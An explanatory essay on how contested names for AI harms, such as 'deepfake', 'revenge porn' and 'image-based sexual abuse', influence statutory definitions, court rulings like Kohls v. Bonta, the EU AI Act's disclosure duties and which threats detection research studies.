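# How contested names for AI harms shape laws and safeguards

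## How a name for a harm can reach a law

People often disagree about what to call a harm done by artificial intelligence (AI). Some call a realistic nude picture of a real person, made with AI and without that person's consent, a "deepfake", while others call it a "digital forgery" or "image-based sexual abuse". A chatbot's false statement may be called a "hallucination", a "confabulation" or "bullshit". Campaigners, company lawyers, legislators and researchers argue over these words because they expect the word that is adopted to affect which conduct becomes illegal, which companies have to act and which problems attract research money. Sometimes it does, but in other cases a scandal, a constitution or an industry's interests would have produced the same rule under any word.

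### Names, definitions and classifications

People who argue about names tend to confuse three things. A name is the word or phrase people use for a harm. A statutory definition is the text in a law that sets what a term covers, whatever the term means in ordinary speech. A legal classification is the body of law under which legislators or judges place the harm, such as fraud, privacy, sexual offences, defamation (false statements that damage a reputation) or product safety.

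The law can define and classify a harm in different ways without changing its name, as asbestosis shows. Shipyard workers who installed insulation breathed in asbestos fibres, and some of them developed this scarring of the lungs. The drafters of a compensation scheme might define asbestosis as scarring that shows on an X-ray after ten years of exposure, so a worker with nine years of exposure could have the disease according to a doctor but not qualify under the scheme. If the law classifies the disease as a workplace injury, the worker may be able to collect from a fund without proving that anyone was at fault. If the law classifies it as the result of a dangerous product, the worker sues the company that made the insulation, and the two sides may fight over what the company knew.

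Legislators can replace the word in a statute's title without changing the definition, or keep a familiar word and widen its definition until it no longer matches ordinary speech.

### Three theories of naming

In *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1980) used the shipyard workers to explain how an injury becomes a legal dispute. Naming is recognising an experience as an injury, as the workers did when they stopped taking for granted that ten years of installing insulation would leave them short of breath. Blaming is holding someone responsible, here the employer or the manufacturer. Claiming is asking that party for a remedy, and if that party refuses, there is a dispute. Felstiner and colleagues suspected that naming may be the critical step, because most injuries don't get past the early steps.

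Their "naming" covers more than choosing between words, since a woman can recognise a faked nude of herself as an injury before she has heard any term for it. Vocabulary probably matters more at the blaming stage. People are more likely to voice a grievance when they can blame someone else for it, especially someone who seems to have acted on purpose. Some words imply a culprit, as "abuse" does and "glitch" does not. The scheme is hard to test, though. *Disputing in Legal and Nonlegal Contexts*, an article in the same field, objected that the stages are indistinct and that many unrecognised injuries have no chance of being recorded. Researchers who study names for harms therefore mostly see the ones that caught on.

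In *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas* (1989), the political scientist Deborah Stone argued that a misfortune becomes a problem officials ought to solve only when someone tells a story in which human action causes the harm, since people put up with what they see as fate. The textbook chapter *Developing Causal Stories* describes her four types of cause. Accidental causes come from luck or nature, such as floods. Intentional causes involve a person or group who knowingly did harm, such as a company that put profits ahead of pollution control. Mechanical causes involve a machine or system that does harm by carrying out somebody's design. Inadvertent causes involve people who act on purpose but cause harm they did not foresee or took too little care to prevent.

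The philosopher Miranda Fricker's book *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) describes people who suffer something for which their society has no concept. Fricker calls this hermeneutical injustice. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice* gives the example of women who had postpartum depression before medicine recognised it, and whose husbands and doctors were suspicious of them. The best-known case is Carmita Wood, who left a job at Cornell University in the mid-1970s (Fricker says the late 1960s) because of a professor's unwanted sexual advances, and who could not make an official understand why. A group of women planning a public meeting about the problem needed a phrase to advertise the meeting and came up with "sexual harassment".

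Wood's case is extreme, because at first Wood could not make full sense of the experience even in private. A milder case from Fricker (2016), in *Epistemic Injustice and the Preservation of Ignorance*, is a better guide to harms done with AI. Joe, in a novel by Ian McEwan, knows that a religious fanatic is stalking him, and almost anyone he told would understand. The police do not, because there is "no appropriate box to tick on their form". The victim of a faked nude is often in Joe's position. Friends grasp the injury at once, while the desk officer or the platform's complaint page offers "fraud", "harassment" and "other". A patient officer helps only a little, so the form itself has to change. Fricker (2017), in *Evolving Concepts of Epistemic Injustice*, stressed that the cause is structural and that the injustice tends to persist even when every listener makes an honest effort.

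### Four routes from a word to a rule

These theories explain why words matter to victims and to politics in general, but not how a word gets from a campaign leaflet into a statute. Campbell (2002) reviewed research on ideas and policy making and concluded that scholars needed to better specify the mechanisms by which ideas affect policy. That applies to names too. There are four plausible mechanisms.

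The name given to a harm can influence which body of law applies to it. That choice can have consequences nobody intended, because once a complainant turns to a court, agency or mediator, that institution determines "the rules of relevance, cast of actors, costs, delays, norms, and remedies", as Felstiner and colleagues write. In their example, people hurt by a defective product want the manufacturer to change how it makes the product, but courts award only money for unintentional wrongs of this kind.

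A name for a harm can also shape what a law requires someone to prove. A law against a harm lists the elements that a prosecutor or claimant must establish, and the common ones for faked images are intent, realism and lack of consent. A realism test requires the fake to be convincing enough for a reasonable person to take it as authentic. Drafters who think of the harm as fakery will be inclined to ask whether the picture could fool anybody, while those who think of it as a violation will ask whether the person in it agreed. A crude, obviously artificial nude is covered by a consent test but not by a realism test.

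The name can also influence who bears the duty. The candidates are usually the person who made the image, the person who shared it, the platform that carried it and the company that built the tool. In Stone's terms, an intentional story about a spiteful user leads to a criminal offence for makers and sharers, with the software counted as a neutral instrument. A mechanical story about the same events, in which designers built an app to undress people, makes the company the obvious target. An inadvertent story, in which a general-purpose image generator lets a few bad requests through, supports a gentler rule, such as a duty to test and filter.

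Finally, officials and researchers count what they have a category for. Felstiner and colleagues saw that any census of injuries faces a difficulty, because a researcher who imposes a definition will miss injuries that fall outside it, while one who lets people define injury for themselves will collect answers that can't be compared. A survey about "deepfakes" and a survey about "sexual images of you that someone shared without permission" would find different numbers of victims in the same town. The numbers then go into grant applications and ministers' speeches, so a category chosen for convenience can determine which problem looks large.

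### One faked nude under four names

Suppose a man copies a photograph of a former colleague, dressed in a winter coat, from her public profile. He uses a phone app to turn it into a nude picture with her face, then posts the result in a group chat of forty people with the caption "made with AI". Nobody in the chat takes it for a real photograph, and one member tells her about it.

If legislators think of the picture as deceptive media, they will group it with fraud and false advertising, and the natural remedy is disclosure, such as a label, a correction, or perhaps removal of unlabeled media. The man has already labeled the picture, so he has complied in full. She is no better off, because such a law protects viewers, none of whom were deceived.

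If a fake sexual picture made from a woman's photograph is called a privacy breach, she becomes the injured party, with a claim for erasure and damages. The lawyer for the man who made it could reply that the photograph was public and the body in the picture is not hers, so he revealed no private fact about her. A privacy law that covers any use of personal data, secret or not, would avoid this objection, since he used her photograph for a purpose she never accepted. But the law would treat the picture much as it treats a leaked address, and its sexual content would count only as an aggravating factor, if at all.

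The name "sexual abuse" fits her own account most closely. It brings in the police, criminal penalties and perhaps support services and anonymity in court. The central question becomes whether she consented, so neither the caption nor the poor quality of the fake is a defence. Making the picture could be an offence even if he had never posted it. But prosecutors have to identify him and prove the case to the criminal standard, which an anonymous account can make impossible, and a conviction does not by itself remove the picture from forty phones. The app's developer has no duty unless legislators add one. Legislators must also be ready to explain why it is right to punish someone for an image of an event that never took place.

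The last name, misuse of a likeness, treats a face as something like property. It doesn't require a picture to be realistic or sexual, and it applies easily to sellers, so it gives her the best argument of the four against an app company that advertises with pictures like hers. It is weak against the man, who sold nothing. A court that asks what she would have charged for a licence will arrive at a small sum, which doesn't reflect the injury because she would not have agreed at any price.

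The ranking would have been different if the man had sent a convincing picture to her employer without a caption. Deception would then have been a large part of the harm, and a law on deceptive media could have applied. Drafters can also close all of these gaps through the definition. A "Deceptive Media Act" could cover any synthetic nude of an identifiable person who has not consented, with or without a label. The name would then remain in the title but have no effect in court.

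### Telling the effect of a name from other causes

Because of that last possibility, a law's title proves little about the name's influence, and each case needs some way to separate the name's effect from other influences. Three tests help, though none is conclusive alone.

One way to test whether a name shaped a law is to check whether a legal requirement follows from the name's meaning. For example, legislators might speak of "deceptive media" and then require proof that the picture could deceive. This match is weak evidence if the drafters had other reasons for the requirement and chose a word to suit it. It is stronger evidence if the requirement exempts conduct that the law's sponsors said they wanted to stop, because the requirement then more likely came from the word than from the law's purpose.

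A second check is to see whether legislatures that face the same events under different names write different rules. Countries and states differ in much besides vocabulary, however, so differences in their rules may have many other causes. *The causal effects of ideas on policies* raises a version of this objection to research that relies on statistical associations and quasi-experiments (comparisons in which nobody assigned the conditions at random). Matching rules are therefore more informative than different ones, because two legislatures that use rival names and still write the same duties give good reason to think the names were not decisive.

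The cleanest way to test a name's effect is to see what changes when the name changes and the definition does not. If prosecutors bring the same cases and platforms remove the same images, the new name had no legal force. It may still have had effects elsewhere, so police records, complaint numbers and research budgets are worth checking as well as judgments. Felstiner and colleagues describe a Chicago television programme in which a woman told how she had won damages from the police for a strip search during a routine traffic citation. Hundreds of women telephoned the station with similar stories. The broadcast changed no rule, but it changed what those women were prepared to call a wrong. The example also shows that law can influence language, since the court victory came before the recognition, so the order of events needs checking in every case.

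Four other explanations can make it look as if a name influenced a law. The most obvious is scandal. A notorious incident often leads to a new word and a new bill in the same month, so the word looks like the cause of the bill. Dates can help test this. If a draft was already circulating under an older name, or the word had been in use for years without any legislation, that suggests the incident prompted the bill.

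The effects of constitutional limits can look more like the effects of a name. Where courts protect speech strongly, a legislature that wants to restrict images may have to write the offence narrowly, requiring proof of intent, proof of harm, or a realism test. A reader who sees a realism test in a law about "fakes" will attribute it to the word, though the drafters may have included it only to satisfy the courts.

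Lobbying makes it harder to tell whether a name helped produce a law. A company that sells image software has reason to prefer a name that places the wrong with the user, and a victims' group has reason to prefer one that covers the company's part in it. If either side gets both the name and the rule it wanted, the two will appear together because the same people pushed for both. The name may have helped persuade legislators, but the lobby may equally have won the rule by other means. Researchers can test this by looking for cases where a lobby lost the argument over the name and still got its rule.

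Existing statutes are possibly the most common of the four routes. Officials facing a new problem turn to laws they already have, because adding a clause to a law on harassment or fraud is quicker than building a new regime. The new harm then falls under the old law's penalties, regulator and requirements for proof, and people may start to call it by the old law's name only afterwards. The sign of this route is an offence that copies the old law's wording, including elements that make little sense for the new harm, such as an expectation of privacy when the photograph was taken, even though no camera was used.

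## "Deepfake": a username that became a legal term

The word "deepfake" began as one person's username. In late 2017 an anonymous user of the discussion site Reddit, called "deepfakes", posted videos that put the faces of famous women onto the bodies of porn performers. The username combines "fake" with "deep learning", the kind of machine learning he used. A Reddit forum for such videos opened on 2 November 2017 and quickly drew several thousand visitors, according to Anderson, an electrical engineer at Stanford University.

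Samantha Cole, a reporter at VICE's technology site Motherboard, tracked him down and published the first in-depth article that December. Cole's headline called the videos "AI-assisted fake porn", before they became known as deepfakes. In a later VICE essay, *Deepfakes Were Created As a Way to Own Women's Bodies*, Cole recalls that by mid-January 2018 people in the Reddit forums had made FakeApp, a program that let anyone run the algorithm. The username became a common noun at about the same time. Another VICE article, *"Deepfake" videos like that Gal Gadot porn are only getting more convincing*, used "deepfake" as the usual term while reporting that Reddit, Twitter and other sites had banned the videos.

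Two American law professors then broadened the term. Chesney and Citron (2018) posted a draft of their article *Deep Fakes* that July, and the *California Law Review* published it the following year. The published version, *Deep Fakes* (2019), notes that the label came from pornography but uses it "more broadly", for every kind of hyper-realistic digital falsification of images, video and audio. It describes the humiliation and fear that victims of sexual fakes may feel, and predicts that most of them will be female. But it opens with a doctored picture of Emma González, a survivor of a school shooting, apparently tearing up the US Constitution, and its subtitle presents the problem as one for privacy, democracy and national security. Its examples of harm to society include fakes that show a candidate committing crimes, released on the eve of an election, and fakes that show soldiers killing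 civilians.

A face-swapped porn clip and a forged presidential speech have little in common except that both look like recordings of something that never happened. Once "deepfake" covered both, looking real became the defining feature, although visitors to the Reddit forum knew the clips were fake.

Mahr (2026), in *Sexualized deepfakes as a socio-technical continuation of gendered power*, argues that this emphasis on deception pushed sexual abuse to the edge of the debate. Mahr cites analyses that found news coverage paid more attention to misinformation and democracy than to gendered abuse, and a 2023 survey by the technology blog Security Hero that found 98% of deepfake videos online were pornographic. The survey counted videos and didn't measure how much harm each kind does. One forged recording of a head of state could reach more people than thousands of clips on a porn site. Still,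 there was a large gap between what people were making and what commentators were discussing.

### What the legal definitions require

Between 2019 and 2021, more than a dozen women in New York discovered fake sexual videos of themselves that a former classmate, Patrick Carey, had posted with their names, addresses and phone numbers. New York had no law covering fake sexual images of adults, so prosecutors could charge Carey only because they identified one victim who had been under age. Mohlin (2025), in *Synthetic Images, Authentic Harms*, uses the case to introduce a survey of state criminal laws on fake sexual images. Of the 22 states that Mohlin lists, only Delaware, Louisiana, Minnesota and Texas use the word "deepfake" in their laws.

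Mohlin finds four ways that laws define a criminal image. One is to use the term "deepfake", usually with a definition. Another is to describe how the image was made, as Indiana does by covering any image that a person creates or alters with software, AI or other digital editing tools. A third, used in Florida and Minnesota, is to define the offence by what the image shows, which may be another person's nude body or a computer-generated body presented as the victim's, or a sexual act in which the victim took no part. The fourth is a realism test, which California and South Dakota use on its own.

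Definitions based on how the image was made have produced odd gaps. Iowa and Virginia require the maker to have used a picture of the victim, while New York requires a picture of somebody else or a computer-generated one. Vermont's legislators took New York's wording and added a phrase that covers the victim's own photographs. Delaware's law mentions generative adversarial networks, an older technique in which one neural network makes images and another tries to spot the fakes, followed by "other digital technology". Mohlin warns that a court could read those last words as limited to similar techniques, which would exclude a fake made by hand in Photoshop. Indiana's wording, by contrast, is so broad that it could cover a digitally drawn political cartoon of a naked statesman.

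The table gives the main clauses of several definitions. Only the first Texas definition includes the maker's intent to deceive.

| Law | Media covered | What the fake must appear to show | How convincing it must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, first version | Video only | A real person doing something that did not happen | No stated level |
| Texas, revised version | Visual material | A real person | A reasonable person finds it "indistinguishable" from an authentic depiction |
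| Minnesota, sexual images | Video, film, sound, photographs and other images | Intimate parts presented as the person's own, or the person in a sexual act | It must depict this "realistically" |
| California, sexual images | Images | The person depicted | A reasonable person would believe it authentic |
| California, elections (AB 2839) | Audio or visual media | Candidates, officials or voting equipment, among others | A reasonable person would take it for an authentic record |
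| EU AI Act, Article 3(60) | Image, audio or video | Existing persons, objects, places, entities or events | It would falsely appear authentic or truthful to "a person" |

Under the Texas law, a maker who announces that a video is fake has a good argument that he had no "intent to deceive". The law's first version also did not cover still photographs, however convincing they looked. *US States Struggle to Define "Deepfakes" and Related Terms* (Williams, 2024) traces the Texas wording to the early idea of a deepfake as a face-swapped video. Minnesota's longer list of media reflects the later spread of the word to still pictures and sound.

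The first Texas definition was also too wide, because it did not mention technology. Mohlin argues that it would cover Kanye West's 2016 music video *Famous*, which shows lifelike nude wax figures of celebrities in bed together, if any of those celebrities had not consented. Yet hardly anyone would call wax models a deepfake. Courts normally apply a statute's own definition, but they may consider a word's ordinary meaning when the definition strays far from it. The ordinary meaning of "deepfake" isn't settled either. Some people think it requires deep learning, and a judge who agreed would acquit someone who had made the same picture with ordinary editing software.

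In this way, a name could have legal force even when the statute defines it. Mohlin presents this as a risk, not as something a court has done, and legislators can avoid it by choosing a word with fewer existing associations. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, a US campaign group, also advises them to choose another word, because perpetrators coined "deepfake". In 2024, Williams found it unclear whether the alternatives gave prosecutors any advantage.

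As a rough check, the survey shows that legislators can adopt the realism test and the word "deepfake" separately. The offences in California, South Dakota and Massachusetts include a test of whether a reasonable person would take the image for a real one, but none of them uses the word "deepfake". Texas used the word for years without stating any level of realism.

### Whom the realism test leaves out

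A realism test has a sensible purpose. Williams points out that it will probably keep *Seinfeld* parodies and holiday e-cards out of court. It also protects cartoonists. In the United States, a law that covered drawings would raise free-speech problems under the First Amendment.

"Realistic" and "believable" are different requirements. A photorealistic nude with "this is AI" printed across it is realistic, but no reasonable person would believe it. Louisiana's statute exempts a recording if a clear disclosure stays visible throughout and would inform a reasonable person that the event was not real. Under Florida's law, a disclaimer is no defence. Where a statute doesn't address disclaimers, a defendant can argue that the label means the image fails the believability test.

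Like labelled images, crude fakes fall outside the test, and skilful ones that show something absurd may too. In January 2024 users of the social media platform X circulated AI-made sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift in implausible settings, which drew more than 45 million views. Mohlin adds that some celebrities appear in so many fake videos that no reasonable person could think them all real. On that reasoning, a woman's case under the test weakens as people make more fakes of her.

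A realism test can also fail private individuals. In 2018, someone fabricated a pornographic video of the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub in retaliation for her outspoken work. Few people believed it, according to Mahr, but she still received a flood of sexual abuse and rape threats. A prosecutor relying only on a realism test would have had to argue that the video could have fooled viewers, even though the people sending the threats did not care whether it was real.

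Mohlin attributes the mismatch to different motives. Someone who fakes a candidate's speech succeeds only if voters believe it, so a realism test fits election law well. People who make sexual fakes mostly want gratification, and they and their audience know the images are false. Yet California uses almost the same reasonable-person wording in its election and penal codes, and Alabama does the same in its election and sexual-image laws. Mohlin calls this copy-and-paste legislation.

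That is fairly good evidence that thinking about deception affected the rules on sexual images. The wish to spare cartoons can't explain the wording, since requiring the image to be realistic, as Mohlin's model law does, would spare them too. Caution about free speech may explain some of it. Hawaii, for instance, punishes disclosure only where the person intended substantial harm or revenge, and Williams reports that clauses of this kind exist to limit restrictions on speech. Such clauses leave a gap, because many makers say that they admire the women they fake. But concern for free speech does not obviously require a law to ask whether anyone would believe the image is authentic, and drafters who had the election wording at hand could save work by reusing it. It is impossible to tell from the statutes how far the shared word "deepfake" encouraged them to do so, and California's sexual-image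 offence doesn't contain the word.

### Europe's disclosure duty and the ordinary photograph

The European Union used the word in its AI Act of 2024 and attached disclosure duties to it. *What constitutes a Deep Fake?* (Meding and Sorge, 2024) divides the definition in Article 3(60) into four conditions. The content must be generated or manipulated with AI. It must be an image, audio or video, so text doesn't count. It must resemble something that exists, which rules out a photorealistic unicorn. And it must falsely appear authentic or truthful to a person.

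The last condition is looser than the American reasonable-person test. Because the Act refers to "a person" rather than an average person, some scholars think a picture that fools only children could qualify. Content can qualify without any intent to deceive and regardless of consent.

Under Article 50(2), companies that provide AI systems must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form. Under Article 50(4), those who use a system to make a deep fake must disclose that the content is artificial, with a lighter duty for evidently artistic, satirical or fictional work. A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

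The dispute over ordinary photographs comes from the word "manipulated". A digital photograph is never a direct record, because the camera interpolates colours, removes noise and corrects lens distortion. Phones now go much further. Some Samsung phones recognise the moon in a picture and add texture that the sensor did not capture. Google's Best Take feature combines several shots taken within about ten seconds so that everyone in a group photo is smiling with their eyes open.

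Meding and Sorge think the moon picture is usually not a deep fake, because it shows the actual moon much as people see it. It could become one if the software mistook something else for the moon. They are more concerned about Best Take, which creates a scene that never occurred. In their example, a group laughs at a joke at one person's expense, and that person stops smiling. If the software puts the smile back, the photograph misrepresents what happened and may well meet the definition.

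Article 50(2) exempts tools that assist with "standard editing" and tools that "do not substantially alter" the input, but the Act defines neither phrase. The second exemption applies when either the data or their meaning stays substantially the same. Meding and Sorge made two altered versions of a photograph. They added a pistol to one, and in the other they slightly changed the brightness around a hand, which a viewer would hardly notice. Measured pixel by pixel, both versions differed from the original by the same average amount, so a company could argue that adding a gun does not substantially alter the data. Meding and Sorge recommend deleting the exemption for unaltered data, and would leave the courts to work out what "deep fake" and "standard editing" mean case by case.

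Critics cited by Meding and Sorge object that the transparency rules protect people who see synthetic content but neglect the victims of fake pornography. Article 50(4) would not apply to the man from the previous section who faked a nude of a former colleague, even if he had left out the caption, because the Act's definition of a deployer (the user of a system) excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes.

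China's rules suggest that legislators would require labels on synthetic content even without the word "deepfake". Chinese regulators chose a neutral technical term, "deep synthesis", for technology that uses deep learning and similar methods to generate or alter text, images, sound, video and virtual scenes. Their regulations have applied since January 2023, and separate measures on labelling AI-generated content took effect in September 2025. Providers have to label synthetic content, much as they do under Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act, which also covers synthetic content in general and not only deep fakes. The Chinese regulations also require providers of tools that edit faces or voices to prompt users to get the consent of the person whose face or voice it is. A law about "deep fakes" could include the same requirement.

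In June 2025 Denmark's government proposed an amendment to copyright law that would let people demand the removal of realistic digital imitations of their face, body or voice shared without their consent, with exceptions for parody and satire. Ministers and newspapers described it as a measure against deepfakes. The EU used the same word, but the Danish plan placed the harm in a different body of law, gave the claim to the person imitated and made consent the central question.

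### Election satire in court

On 26 July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos under the name "Mr Reagan", posted a mock advertisement for Kamala Harris's presidential campaign in which an AI imitation of her voice described her as the "ultimate diversity hire". Kohls had labelled the video as parody, but California's governor, Gavin Newsom, denounced it and on 17 September signed two laws on election deepfakes. AB 2655, the Defending Democracy from Deepfake Deception Act, required large platforms to take down user-reported deceptive posts about candidates. AB 2839 prohibited people from knowingly spreading "materially deceptive" election communications with malice in the 120 days before an election and in some cases for 60 days afterwards, according to Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California*.

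Kohls sued within minutes, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), the case page of the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents him. AB 2839 allowed satire that carried a disclaimer in a prescribed format, but his lawyers said the required text was too large to fit on his videos. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), federal judge John Mendez blocked the law while the case continued, because California had not chosen the least restrictive way of pursuing its aim. He struck it down permanently on 29 August 2025 in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025).

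Mendez found that AB 2839 discriminated in three ways. It singled out speech about elections, punished fakes that could harm a candidate but not fakes that could help one, and let candidates and broadcasters post deceptive content with a disclaimer while holding others to stricter rules. Such laws must pass strict scrutiny, the most demanding test in American constitutional law. Mendez agreed that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections from political deepfakes, but found that the law went further than necessary because the state could have relied on fact-checking and opposing speech. He also found the law too vague for speakers to know what it prohibited.

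California's lawyers had tried to avoid strict scrutiny by comparing election deepfakes to defamation and fraud, which US courts have long allowed governments to punish. Mendez looked at the elements of each. Defamation law deals with actual injury to a reputation, while AB 2839 covered content merely "reasonably likely" to cause harm, including harm to a candidate's "electoral prospects". Fraud requires that somebody relied on the lie and was harmed as a result. AB 2839 required neither, so a video could be deceptive under the law without being fraud.

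The word "deepfake" had little effect on the case. California's lawyers defined it in a footnote as media in which someone's likeness, image or voice "is digitally created or swapped with another person's". That definition does not require deception. The part of AB 2839 that Mendez struck down used the term "materially deceptive", which has its own definition. The ruling depended on the topic of the speech and on who could be punished for it, so Mendez would have had the same objections to a law against "synthetic election media".

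Mendez had struck down AB 2655 earlier that month. Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025) reported that he ruled on 5 August for X, which Elon Musk owns, and the other challengers. He based the ruling on Section 230, a federal statute that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. California appealed on 19 September 2025, and both sides had filed briefs by March 2026. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute listed no decision from the appeals court as of August 2026.

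Laws on sexual images have done better in court. The supreme courts of Illinois, Vermont and Minnesota have all upheld statutes against sharing real intimate pictures without consent, accepting that the state may protect people's privacy this way. Williams noted in 2024 that courts had not yet thoroughly tested many of the laws on synthetic pictures. Even so, the arguments that defeated AB 2839 are much weaker against a law on fake nudes, because a picture of a private person's invented body has little to do with political debate and has an identifiable victim. Kohls's parody and Carey's videos are both called deepfakes, but constitutional law treats them differently, largely regardless of the term.

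### What researchers studied

The name may have had more effect on scientists than on judges, because scientists are free to choose their problems. *What Exactly is a Deepfake?* (Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan, 2025) examines how academics define the term. The researchers searched Google Scholar for "deepfake" together with "artificial intelligence" and kept 826 of the thousand most relevant results. A language model extracted and classified the definitions, and the researchers checked by hand 120 cases in which the model's reasoning didn't match its answer. Of the 659 papers that contained a definition, 624 (94.7%) described deepfakes as deceptive and 110 (16.7%) described non-deceptive uses, with some papers counted in both groups.

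The 94.7% figure for deception partly reflects how the categories were defined. Liu and colleagues counted a use as deceptive if it was meant to mislead people about authenticity, and as non-deceptive if it was legitimate and open about being artificial, such as entertainment or teaching. A nude captioned as fake but made to humiliate someone fits neither description. The study placed research on non-consensual sexual images in the deceptive group, so the figure does not distinguish scholars worried about fooled voters from those worried about abused women. It does show that few academics who use the word consider it neutral.

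In *The Deepfakes We Missed*, Raza (2026) used keyword rules to sort 438 papers on deepfakes by threat, to measure what researchers try to detect. The papers dated from 2017 to 2025 and came mostly from major conferences and journals in machine learning, computer vision and signal processing. Forty-nine, including surveys and work on watermarks, addressed no particular threat. Of the remaining 389, 276 (71.0%) dealt with face-swapped or talking-head video of public figures and 111 (28.5%) with cloned voices. One paper dealt with intimate images that people make of private individuals they know, one with fakes that spread through messaging apps, and none with live fakes, such as a cloned voice on a phone call. None of the 13 most cited benchmarks, the standard datasets for comparing detectors, covered intimate images of private people.

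Raza found no documented case in which a deepfake video changed a result in the 2024 elections, although the United States, India, Indonesia, the United Kingdom and the European Union all voted that year. The closest candidate was an audio recording that circulated in Slovakia in 2023. Meanwhile, sexual deepfakes affected more than 500 schools in South Korea, and a finance worker at the engineering firm Arup paid out $25 million after a video call in which every other participant was synthetic. Defenders of the research could reply that it deterred election fakes, or that the worst is yet to come. Raza accepts that a later election may go differently, but answers the deterrence argument by pointing out that journalists and ordinary users, not detection software, caught most of the fakes that did appear.

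The 71.0% figure needs careful reading because Raza's category includes videos of actors as well as politicians, and several of its ten benchmarks use paid actors or faces gathered from the internet. Much of this research is therefore about faces in general, and a good face-swap detector might catch some sexual fakes too. Raza looked for papers that trained a detector on a standard face benchmark and tested it on intimate images, and found none. A detector could easily fail such a test. A tool that undresses a photograph leaves the real face in place and invents the body, so a detector that examines faces may have no fake face to detect.

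The count of one paper also partly reflects the search terms. The collection included only papers whose title or abstract contained a term such as "deepfake", "face-swap" or "non-consensual intimate". It could have missed work on the same problem by researchers who wrote only of "image-based sexual abuse", or who built tools to find abuse images of children. Raza also concedes that the collection under-represents conferences on security and on how people use computers, where research centred on victims is more likely to appear, and that nobody checked the sorting against a hand-labelled sample. Raza calculates that the share for public-figure video would fall only to about half even if every low-confidence classification were wrong. The ranking is probably reliable, but the near-absence of work on intimate images is less certain.

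Raza offers three explanations for the pattern, none of which is the word "deepfake" itself. First, researchers inherit benchmarks, and papers that use a familiar dataset and score are easier to publish than papers that must justify a new test. Second, ethics and law make some data nearly unusable. Anyone can share celebrity interviews, but researchers can't circulate non-consensual nudes as freely, and they can't collect abuse images of children at all. Third, a fake video of a head of state brings international headlines, hearings and calls for funding, while each fake of a classmate gets little coverage.

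The problem of data accounts for most of the missing benchmarks on intimate images, and it would exist under any name. The word's history is another reason to doubt that it had much influence. "Deepfake" came from pornography, so if its original associations had guided researchers, they would have started with sexual images. Chesney and Citron's broader use of the word, along with press attention to politics, shifted the focus toward elections. The word may still have contributed to the gap by making concern about one kind of fake look like concern about all of them, so that funders could support "deepfake detection" without noticing which deepfakes the detectors were for.

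The "fake" in "deepfake" could matter too, since it draws attention to whether an image is real, which software can score. But digital forensics specialists were already looking for signs of alteration before 2017, and they would presumably have tried to detect the new videos whatever anyone called them.

Cloned voices are the closest comparison. Raza notes that researchers on fake speech have their own benchmarks, which they describe as "anti-spoofing" rather than deepfake detection, and that models trained on one family of benchmarks are rarely tested on the other. Here the two names match two separate bodies of work on nearly the same threat. However, the anti-spoofing benchmarks grew out of efforts to protect systems that identify people by voice, so the names may differ only because two groups of engineers started from different problems.

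## "Revenge porn", "image-based sexual abuse" and "digital forgery"

The campaign to rename the sharing of sexual pictures without consent is older than the word "deepfake". In the early 2000s popular websites encouraged men to post nude photographs of ex-girlfriends as "revenge" for a break-up, and "revenge porn" became the everyday name for the practice. Mike Stabile of the Free Speech Coalition, the US adult industry's trade group, told The 19th, a news site, that before that people said "sex tape". He would rather call the video of Paris Hilton that an ex-boyfriend leaked "non-consensual intimate imagery" (NCII). Many platforms and researchers now use NCII for any nude or sexual image, real or synthetic, made or shared without the consent of the person shown.

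### The case against the old name

Campaigners object to both words in "revenge porn". "Revenge" presumes a motive and suggests that the victim provoked the abuse. Rigotti, McGlynn and Benning (2024), in *Image-Based Sexual Abuse and EU Law*, add that the phrase covers only malicious ex-partners. It leaves out people who hide cameras in toilets and changing rooms, threaten to publish pictures but never do, or make fake nudes of strangers.

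"Porn" suggests a product that someone can enjoy. Pornography is normally a legal business between consenting adults, so the word also hints that the woman in the picture agreed to be in it. Norma Buster, who works for a victims' law firm and has done online sex work, told The 19th that the phrase "revenge porn" can also stigmatise sex workers, who may be victims of the same abuse.

The best-known alternative is "image-based sexual abuse" (IBSA). Two law professors in England, Clare McGlynn and Erika Rackley, promoted it in 2016 and 2017, though they traced its first use to an Australian newspaper report of October 2015. They use it for any creating, taking or sharing of intimate images without consent, including altered images, and for threats to share them. The term implies that the wrong lies in the lack of consent, whatever the motive, and that the law should class it with sexual offences.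 The second idea draws on Liz Kelly's work of the late 1980s, which described sexual violence as a continuum from everyday sexism to rape.

According to Rigotti and colleagues, American scholars more often classify the harm as an invasion of sexual privacy, while Europeans speak of sexual autonomy. The American preference may come partly from state courts that upheld laws on intimate pictures on privacy grounds.

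### Did "revenge" get into the statutes?

If the name "revenge porn" influenced legislators, we would expect their laws to require something like a vengeful motive, and some do. Hawaii's legislators kept their clause on substantial harm or revenge when they extended the offence to composite images that appear to show a real person. Georgia's law covers "falsely created" images, but sharing one is a crime only if it causes the victim financial loss or amounts to harassment, meaning conduct intended to cause substantial emotional harm. Several EU countries also require proof of harm or of the offender's motive.

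Clauses like these exempt people who act for money, status or pleasure. *Identifying Image-Based Sexual Abuse* (Thompson, McNamara and colleagues, 2024) describes message groups in which men swap stolen or leaked pictures as a kind of social currency. A man who trades pictures there may never have met the woman in them and may hope she never finds out, so a prosecutor in Georgia would struggle to show that he meant to distress her.

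Free speech is the obvious rival explanation, since requiring malice makes an offence narrower and easier to defend under strict scrutiny. State high courts in Illinois, Indiana, Minnesota, Nebraska, Texas and Vermont have upheld laws against sharing real intimate pictures, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025). Most applied strict scrutiny, and the laws they upheld have demanding requirements for the offender's state of mind, either knowledge or a specific intent.

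However, a law that requires only knowledge can survive a court challenge. The Illinois statute does not require malice, and the Illinois Supreme Court upheld it in 2019. Many states had written their laws by then without knowing how courts would rule, so cautious drafters had good reason to add an intent clause, even though it turned out to be unnecessary.

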